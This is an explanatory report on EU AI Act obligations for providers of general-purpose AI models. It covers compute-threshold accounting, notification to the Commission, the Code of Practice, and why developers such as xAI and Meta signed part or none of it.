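# How frontier AI developers organize compliance with the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

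## What does EU law ask of the developers of the most advanced models?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of the rules concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers the models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop and that many of these products run on. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties under that chapter. They must test their models for dangerous capabilities, keep the risks acceptable, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also be able to show the European Commission, the EU's executive, that they have done so. A company therefore needs to make people responsible for deciding whether a model is safe enough to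 release and for proving to the regulator how it reached that decision.

### Which models and which companies

The Act's *Article 3*, which the European Commission publishes online, defines a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different products. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under its guidelines, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in which developers count training compute) and if it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. A model above that threshold may still fall outside the definition if it does only one narrow thing, and a smaller model may qualify if its abilities are broad enough. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the Court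 of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that the rules also apply to providers outside the EU, including the American developers. A business that adapts another company's model seldom becomes a provider. Under the guidelines, it does so only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and even then it has to document only its own changes.

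Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. A provider can do this through a download, a cloud service, its own app or an API (a connection through which other companies' software calls the model). Internal use is harder to classify. The Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Recital 97, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, exempts purely internal use that does neither. It also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and it excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before their release.

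Those sentences are hard to reconcile when a company keeps its strongest model in-house for months and has it write code or run experiments. The text supports reading this either as research before release or as use of a model with systemic risk.

"Systemic risk" has a narrower meaning in the Act than in ordinary speech. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss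 of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *Article 51* describes two ways a model can enter this class. It may have "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Or the Commission may designate it as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement.

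Since the definition compares each model with the best ones in existence, the class should stay small. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice (discussed below) assumed it would include 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of those rules published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. However, a fixed compute threshold does not rise as the best models advance. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) puts the number of models above the threshold at about 33 in July 2025. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because one company can have several models above the threshold. But the chairs also cited estimates of hundreds of such models within a few years, and they urged the Commission to use its power to adjust the threshold.

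### The duties

For every GPAI model, dangerous or not, the European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider to:

- write technical documentation that covers training, testing and evaluation results, keep it current, and hand it over on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers;
- give documentation to companies that want to build products on the model, so that they understand what it can and cannot do and can meet their own obligations;
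- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the notices by which rights holders refuse the use of their work;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on the AI Office's template.

Providers must also cooperate with the authorities, and those outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A provider is exempt from the two documentation duties if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights, architecture and usage information public. This exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

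These duties concern information and copyright, and a company could meet all of them with a model that helps people build weapons. Article 55 addresses such dangers by adding four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which the Commission's FAQ summarises. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model do harm), and record the results. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use. It must track and document serious incidents, such as deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. It must also protect the model and the hardware that holds it from theft and misuse.

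The list is deliberately short. A safety team can't tell from it how many tests are enough, what level of risk is acceptable, or how many days count as "undue delay."

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in those details. Soder and Prović explain the need for it: precise rules for a fast-moving technology go out of date, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. The EU normally writes a broad law and leaves the detail to its standards bodies, but they can take years, and the duties were due to start in August 2025. The AI Office therefore ran a quicker process, in which thirteen independent experts led the drafting over eleven months and more than 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments commented on successive versions.

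Two of the Code's three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, are for providers of GPAI models in general and detail the obligations in Article 53. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Transparency chapter requires signatories to fill in a standard form for each model, keep it for at least ten years, and respond within 14 days to requests from companies that build on the model. The Copyright chapter deals mostly with the software that collects training data from the web. This software must not bypass paywalls, and it must follow machine-readable opt-outs and exclude sites that European authorities have listed as persistent infringers.

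The third chapter, Safety and Security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk, and its ten commitments spell out Article 55.

| No. | Subject | What the signatory undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and Security Framework | Write, apply and update a company-wide document on how it assesses, accepts and mitigates systemic risk |
| 2 | Risk identification | Work out which systemic risks the model poses, and develop scenarios for each |
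| 3 | Risk analysis | Test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and keep monitoring after release |
| 4 | Risk acceptance | Set criteria for acceptable risk, and go ahead only if the model meets them |
| 5 | Safety mitigations | Build safeguards that withstand attempts to get round them |
| 6 | Security mitigations | Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access |
| 7 | Model Report | Report to the AI Office on the model, its risks and its safeguards, and keep the report current |
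| 8 | Responsibility | Assign roles and resources for managing systemic risk, and promote a healthy risk culture |
| 9 | Serious incidents | Track, document and report them, with shorter deadlines for graver harms |
| 10 | Records and publication | Keep records for at least ten years, and publish summaries where this helps to reduce risk |

Under Commitments 2 to 6, the signatory identifies the risks before release, analyses each one and compares the result with its own acceptance criteria. These criteria are usually systemic risk tiers, which are levels of capability or risk that call for stronger safeguards. If the model does not meet the criteria, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the process. In the meantime, it may have to withhold the model or withdraw one it has already released. These requirements apply to development and internal use as well as sale, so in principle they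 can stop a training run.

The strength of that promise depends on criteria that the company writes itself. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable and at least one to lie beyond what the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin and explain to the AI Office why the whole arrangement keeps risk acceptable. But the Code gives no figure for acceptable risk, so two signatories could set different limits and both comply.

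Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company must meet the same duties whether or not it signs. Under Article 53, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical norm from its standards bodies. A company that follows such a standard would be presumed to comply, but the article attaches no such presumption to the Code. A company that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. According to the FAQ, the same choice exists for the systemic-risk duties.

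In practice, companies may be less free to choose their own method of compliance than this suggests. Soder and Prović expect companies that do so to face closer scrutiny, and they point out that the Code shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act. That seems right, because these companies still have to persuade officials who can compare their methods with the Code. Even for signatories, the protection is limited. A company that follows the Copyright chapter can still lose a copyright case, because the courts decide what copyright law requires.

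### The calendar

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and any provider that has placed a new model on the EU market since then has had to meet them from the start. For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce them. It also promised that if signatories did not carry out every commitment at once, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and help them do so. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties, including with fines.

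Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In July 2025 the chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market, so the later date applies to all three, but not to their successors. Because these companies replace their models so quickly, the extra two years probably matter less for frontier models than for older models that stay in use.

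In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, six days before enforcement began. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that the Omnibus extended the deadlines for high-risk AI systems. It gave GPAI providers very little relief. The Commission's online edition of the Act flags the passages that the Omnibus changed, and it flags none in Articles 51 and 53. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) also describes the main obligations for these models as generally unchanged.

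The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed who supervises the products built on GPAI models. The Commission already had sole authority over the models themselves. Its AI Office now also has sole authority over an AI system if the system and its model come from the same corporate group, even when different subsidiaries develop them. Some exceptions remain, notably where a specialised national authority supervises the sector. A company that offers a chatbot on its own model will therefore mostly deal with one supervisor for both.

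Companies of that kind also face new rules for their AI systems. The Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material because they lack reasonable safeguards. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the ban's starting date. It also notes that providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 get more time to meet the Act's rule on labelling synthetic content. Neither change affects a provider's obligations for the model itself.

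### Compliance and risk management

Article 55 sets out the results a company must achieve and lets the company decide which department is responsible for them. Large companies often divide this work between a compliance function, whose staff make sure the company meets its legal duties and can prove it, and a risk management function, whose staff judge how large the risks are and whether the company has them under control.

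Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is unusually good at biology. A compliance officer would ask whether the Model Report is complete, describes the tests the company actually ran, and will reach the AI Office on time. A risk manager would ask whether the model could help an untrained person make a pathogen, and whether the safeguards would hold if that person kept trying. A company can file a complete report on time and still badly underestimate the model's danger, or it can handle the danger well and miss a deadline.

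Many banks and other large companies organize this work using the three lines model, which separates the people who take risks, the people who challenge them and the people who audit both. In an AI company, the teams that train and release its models would form the first line, risk management and compliance staff the second, and internal auditors who report to the board the third.

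## How does a developer know it has crossed the compute threshold, and what must it tell the Commission?

Before these people can do their jobs, the company has to know which of its models come under Article 55. For most developers, that depends on the total computation used to train the model. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. The company must calculate the total from its own records, usually before training starts.

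The rules for counting compute are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025). The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines since. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates in April and July 2026 for guidelines on these models, but the content it describes matches the 2025 text.

### What counts

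The presumption is based on cumulative training compute. Under Recital 111 of the Act, this includes compute used for all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. As a general rule, the Commission says a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This always includes compute that directly updates the parameters, the numerical values that a model learns.

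Pre-training, the long first run on a huge body of data, normally uses the most compute. Fine-tuning on selected examples comes later and uses less. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores and shifts towards the behaviour that scored well. Although the annex doesn't name reinforcement learning, this training clearly counts because it updates the model's parameters. The compute used to generate the attempts should probably count too, because the model learns from them.

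Synthetic data is training data generated by a model. If the data isn't publicly accessible, the provider must count the compute used to generate it, including any data it discarded, so a team that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. A provider that merges the weights of existing models, or starts from existing weights, must also count the compute used to produce those weights.

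The Commission lets providers leave out the compute they spend on:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming, which diagnose the model without improving it;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which help only through what the staff learn from them;
- training a "parent" model whose outputs then teach a smaller one, a technique known as distillation;
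- training auxiliary models, such as the reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning;
- recalculating intermediate values to save memory.

The compute used in an experiment to generate data doesn't count toward the threshold if the researchers discard the results, but it presumably starts to count once someone uses the data to train the main model.

For models without systemic risk, the count covers only the compute that directly updates the parameters. A company may therefore need two totals for the same model, one for the 10^23 threshold and one for 10^25.

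### Two ways to estimate the total

The first method starts from the model's architecture. Training consists of passes through a neural network, so the total is the number of passes multiplied by the operations in each. For a large, dense language model this comes to roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes). The 6 reflects about two operations per parameter when the model processes a token and about four when it works backwards to correct itself. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

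A model is "dense" if every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula overstates their total compute if P includes every parameter. Their developers have to count the operations in each pass.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak they achieved. The Commission applies this formula to an image model that used 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation, the result is about 10^23 FLOP. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

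Providers can use either method, or another one, if in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. There are good reasons for this wide tolerance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses how hard it is to estimate compute for complex architectures and the need for standardised methods. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the paper in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*.

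### Why the teams need one ledger

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the threshold. Two other teams work on the model.

| Stage | Team | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
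| Reinforcement learning | Post-training | 0.7 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data generation | Data | 0.5 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |

The model ends up 2% above the threshold, although no team crossed it alone. The pre-training team used almost 90% of the compute and could truthfully report that it had stayed below the threshold. If the company left out either of the smaller items, it would wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold too. It would make the same mistake if the data team kept one sample in ten and logged only the compute used to produce those, because the total would then be 9.75 × 10^24.

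The hardware method is just as sensitive here. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation, would take about 26 days to complete the pre-training run. If the engineers later found that utilisation had been 45% over those 26 days, pre-training alone would come to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP.

The 30% tolerance doesn't help the provider much. Under the guidelines, a provider can compare its estimate with the threshold without adding a safety margin. But if actual compute can be 30% higher than the estimate, a model with an estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could have crossed the threshold. A sensible provider would set its internal alert near that level.

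The guidelines require a provider whose forecast is below the threshold to monitor its actual and expected compute closely, throughout training and the rest of the model's life. This seems very hard to do if three teams keep separate records. The guidelines don't prescribe a ledger, but a useful one would list every planned and finished run with its compute, how that compute was estimated, and why the run was counted or left out.

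The ledger should group runs by pre-training run rather than by product name. The Commission regards everything the provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, so a company could sell three versions under three names and still have one model to account for. It is less clear how to treat training after release, because Recital 111 refers to compute used before deployment, while the guidelines call for monitoring throughout the model's life. It is safer to keep adding compute used after release to the model's total.

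A company needs to forecast its compute because it may have to notify the Commission before the model crosses the threshold. Suppose the original plan allowed 0.2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, for a forecast total of 9.7 × 10^24. Halfway through pre-training, the head of research approves an increase to 0.7 × 10^24. The company now knows that the model will cross the threshold, so its two weeks to notify have begun, even though the extra training may be months away. If only the people who schedule the chips hear about the decision, the deadline can pass before the legal team learns of the increase.

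One named person should therefore be responsible for the compute total. That person must see every change of plan and have the authority to start a notification without first persuading the research teams. The simplest safeguard is to require a ledger entry before anyone allocates a large block of compute.

### Notification

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. Recital 112 explains that companies allocate compute well in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. The Commission concludes that providers should estimate the model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start at that point. Providers that were already training such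 a model on 2 August 2025, or had planned one by then, had two weeks from that date to notify the Commission.

The notification can be short. It must give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. In the example above, 1.02 × 10^25 rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, which appears to be exactly at the threshold, so the provider would have to make clear in its description of the method that the total exceeds it.

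The guidelines don't specify a form, portal or address for filing. The European Commission's FAQ mentions only the AI Office as the recipient. A developer should therefore agree on a channel with the AI Office in advance and keep proof of the filing date.

### Arguing that the model poses no systemic risk

A provider can use the notification to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, but the provider bears the burden of proof. Its best argument is usually that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. To support this, it should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is still in training. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's architecture, its training data and techniques, the tools it will use and how much text it can handle at once.

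The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time, so the standard rises as they improve. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The developer in the example would have a reasonable case, at least on compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, about ten times the total in the example.

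Safeguards do not qualify a model for an exemption. If a model can help someone design a weapon but refuses to, the Commission still regards it as posing the risk and counts the refusals only as mitigation under Article 55.

Filing an argument doesn't suspend the duties. If the Commission plans to reject it, the provider receives a draft decision, can see the file and may respond. A rejection confirms that the duties have applied since the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end only from the day the provider learns of the decision, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The guidelines set no deadline for the decision, so even a company that expects to win has to start its risk assessment. A developer that releases models every few months may get the answer too late to avoid any of the work.

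### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model that no provider has notified. It may do so if a model below the threshold has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The provider's extra duties then begin when it learns of the decision. The Commission may also designate a model if the provider should have notified it but failed to. In that case, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may also fine the company for failing to notify.

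A provider whose model the Commission designated for its capabilities or impact can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

### Duties before release

The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, even if smaller experimental runs came before it. From that point, a provider of a model with systemic risk must continuously assess and mitigate the risks, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions, including release. It must protect the weights while they are still on the training cluster, and it may have to report a serious incident that occurs before any customer has used the model.

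Giving a company a provider's duties during training is legally awkward, because a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. The Commission deals with this by addressing companies that train a model with a view to placing it on the market. Its Service Desk likewise states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that providers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

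The guidelines don't clearly require a company to notify the Commission of a model that it trains for its own researchers and doesn't intend to release. But if the company later uses the model to run an essential part of a service for customers, it has placed the model on the market, and it would have to explain why it is notifying a model that crossed the threshold a year earlier. The ledger should therefore include internal models from the beginning. The AI Office encourages informal contact during training, and a company in this position has good reason to ask before the run begins whether it must notify.

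### Companies that modify someone else's model

A company that modifies another developer's model can use the same arithmetic to work out whether it has become a provider itself. The usual limit is a third of the original compute. For the model in the example, that is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or further training on about 5.7 trillion tokens. An ordinary fine-tuning job on 10 billion tokens would use 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the limit.

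Often the second company doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it. It then uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model. It must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties, because the Commission assumes that the original developer could not have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk.

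The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large today. The test also seems to leave a gap. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP is above the threshold, but the first company stayed below it and the second added less than a third. Read literally, the guidelines require neither to notify. However, the one-third test is only indicative, and the Commission could still treat the second company as a provider if the model's capabilities had changed enough. Even a modest amount of fine-tuning can matter, since it can remove a model's safeguards.

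### Is compute the right measure?

The law infers what a model can do from the compute used to train it. That inference becomes less reliable as better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, from the German trade publication Digital Magazin, argues that an efficient model below the threshold may be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it. CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, objects on legal grounds that a one-dimensional compute threshold departs from the principle of technology neutrality in the Act's initial definition of AI systems.

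Distillation creates a further problem. A developer can train a very large model, keep it in-house and use its outputs to train a small one for sale. If those outputs stay private, the compute used to generate them counts towards the small model, but the far larger amount used to train the parent doesn't. The loophole may be smaller than it seems, because the guidelines also list distillation among the techniques by which a provider develops one and the same model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, takes a similar view of the lower threshold, saying that smaller variants count as GPAI models if the larger ones they came from did. That reading is convincing for a compressed version of the same network, but less so for a new model pre-trained from scratch on the parent's outputs.

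Many models now perform better on hard problems if they can spend longer answering, which uses more compute. This inference-time compute doesn't count as training, so a company can make its product considerably more capable without adding to the total measured against the threshold.

The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but defends it as practical, because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can also estimate it before the model exists, which no capability test allows. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports compute for now because developers must track it anyway and the volume of data is less informative about a model. It calls for a capability-based test as an option, but concedes that benchmarks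 saturate quickly and lack a standard approach.

Researchers working for the Commission have explored alternatives. Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying the most advanced models with a simple measure of capability that combines results from varied benchmarks. A third study, described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, proposes also considering how many people use a model.

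These methods could supplement the threshold, but they can't easily replace it as an early warning. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI treats compute as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, which seems the most defensible use of it. There must then be a way to correct the filter's mistakes, both when it catches models it shouldn't and when it misses models it should catch. Providers have an incentive to contest a classification they consider too strict, but capable models below the threshold are classified only if the Commission is willing to designate them. It has yet to make that a priority. In *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February that the Commission had moved the criteria for designation down its list of priorities for the year, according to an internal document.

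### How many models are above the line?

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch infers it from benchmark performance. The true number of such models is probably higher, because Epoch can't count models that companies don't disclose. Its total is also the same as the one Soder and Prović gave for July 2025, so it may not include many later releases.

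*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicts that the number of models above the threshold will grow rapidly, to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

The Commission can raise the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold was apparently still 10^25 when enforcement began in August.

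Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would exempt the company in the example, but it would delay the growth in the number of models above the threshold by only a few years. Epoch projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, roughly as many as it has counted above 10^25, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

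## Why do some developers sign the Code of Practice, some sign part of it and some refuse?

Developers must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign the Code of Practice, but they can choose whether to use the Code to prove that they do. Most of the leading American and European developers have signed the whole Code, xAI has signed one chapter, and Meta and the leading Chinese developers have signed none of it.

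### Who has signed

In September 2026, the official list on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included 21 companies that had signed the whole Code and one that had signed a single chapter. No change seems to have been reported by the beginning of December.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 12 others |
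| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, among others |

The list of signatories grew at first and then shrank. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025, and the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 on 3 February 2026. The second figure matches an earlier version of the European Commission's list, which had 28 full signatories plus xAI. Eight of those 28 are no longer on the list, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and AI Studio Delta has joined.

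The Commission doesn't appear to have explained the removals. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed them after concluding that they had no GPAI model and were unlikely to provide one, since only current or future providers can sign. None of them is a frontier developer, and all the large developers on the earlier list are still listed.

Most of the 21 probably don't have a model with systemic risk either. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a provider with no such model and no plans for one may still sign the Safety and Security chapter, if it specifies which of its models it will apply the chapter to. The length of the list is therefore a poor guide to how many companies have to carry out the heavier commitments.

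Meta still refuses to sign the GPAI Code, though in July 2026 it signed a separate EU code of practice on marking AI-generated content. The European Commission names Meta among the prominent companies that signed that code's first section.

### What signing gives a company in law

Signing does not give a company a safe harbour. Under the Code's objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with Articles 53 and 55. A signatory could carry out every step in its framework and still underestimate how much its model helps people attack computer networks. The AI Office could then accept that the company had followed the steps in good faith but conclude that it had not adequately mitigated the risk. The law firm Jones Day (2025) also advises that adherence does not eliminate regulatory risk.

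In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) commits to focusing its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. This is useful to them because competent lawyers could argue for months about whether a company has done enough under Article 55. The Code breaks much of that argument into smaller questions that a compliance team can prepare for, such as whether the company sent its Model Report on time and whether the model met the company's own acceptance criteria.

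The Commission also promises signatories "increased trust" because they are open about the measures they take. Trust has no legal definition, and a company would struggle to enforce this promise in court.

The effect on fines is more concrete, though still discretionary. When the Commission sets a fine, it may treat commitments that a company has implemented in line with the Code as a mitigating factor, but a signature alone doesn't count. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion risks a fine of up to €3 billion. If adherence to the Code reduced that maximum fine by a tenth, the company would save €300 million.

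A company that signs the Code can withdraw at any time. Signing also doesn't commit it to a stricter version later, because the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign again when it updates the text. A company that withdrew, however, would have to show the AI Office some other basis for its compliance, probably at short notice, and explain its change of mind to customers and the press.

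The Commission can approve the Code through an implementing act (a binding measure that needs no new legislation), which would give the Code "general validity" in the EU. It does not appear to have done so. The guidelines don't explain what approval would mean for companies that refused to sign, but it would presumably make it much harder for them to argue that the Code's measures are optional.

### Why most of the large developers signed

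The AI Office offered signatories streamlined compliance, more predictability and a lighter administrative burden (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in July 2025 that Microsoft would probably sign and that it particularly welcomed a less formal benefit, the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre republished his remarks alongside Meta's refusal. A developer that releases several models a year benefits from a supervisor that will discuss problems before release, because fixing them afterwards could mean withdrawing a product that customers already depend on.

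A company may sign the Code despite having concerns about it. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced on 30 July 2025 that Google would sign, but warned that the Act and the Code risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. He was worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that would slow approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets.

Those complaints overlap a good deal with Meta's, so they can't alone explain why one company signed and the other refused. Customers may be part of the reason. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI services to European businesses that have their own duties under the Act, and a supplier's signature reassures those customers' lawyers. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the list of signatories, many of which sell to other companies.

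Signatories can also use the Code to present work they already do. Two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. This is OpenAI's own account, so it is evidence of how the company wants the AI Office to see its work rather than of how well the work is done.

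### xAI's partial signature

xAI announced on X on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were profoundly detrimental to innovation and that the copyright provisions clearly overreached.

xAI has a reasonable case on copyright. The Copyright chapter expands the Act's single duty to have a copyright policy into five measures, and a signatory that carries out all five can still lose in court. However, the drafters had already compromised somewhat. The law firm Covington (2025) points out that the final text drops the previous draft's commitment to obtain adequate information about training content that signatories had not gathered themselves.

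The objection is weaker for the Transparency chapter, because the Act already requires nearly all the information it covers. *Transparency Chapter*, by Oliver and Bommasani, describes the chapter's Model Documentation Form as a way to compile that information in one place. The form also indicates whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or the companies that build on the model. By not signing the chapter, xAI avoids some specific terms, such as the 14-day deadline for answering those companies. It still has to produce much the same documents, and it could use the form without signing.

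The Commission applies the benefits of signing chapter by chapter, so a company that opts out of one loses the easier route to demonstrating compliance with the duties that chapter covers. xAI is therefore a signatory for Article 55 but not for Article 53, and it has to demonstrate compliance in two different ways for the same model. Evaluation results belong both in the technical documentation under Article 53 and in the Model Report under the Code. One person at xAI should check that the results match in both documents, because the AI Office can ask for both.

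### Meta's refusal

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the company's refusal on 18 July 2025. He objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also shared the fear of some European businesses that such rules would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the companies that want to build on it.

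Kaplan didn't specify which measures he meant, but there are several candidates. Under Commitment 8, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture, and the Code also calls for a company-wide framework and written criteria for acceptable risk. Article 55 mentions none of these. They could all be defended as necessary for assessing and mitigating risk in a large organisation, but that defence is stronger for the criteria than for culture. A developer can't tell whether it has reduced a risk enough until it has decided what "enough" is, whereas it could plausibly meet the legal duty without the commitment on culture.

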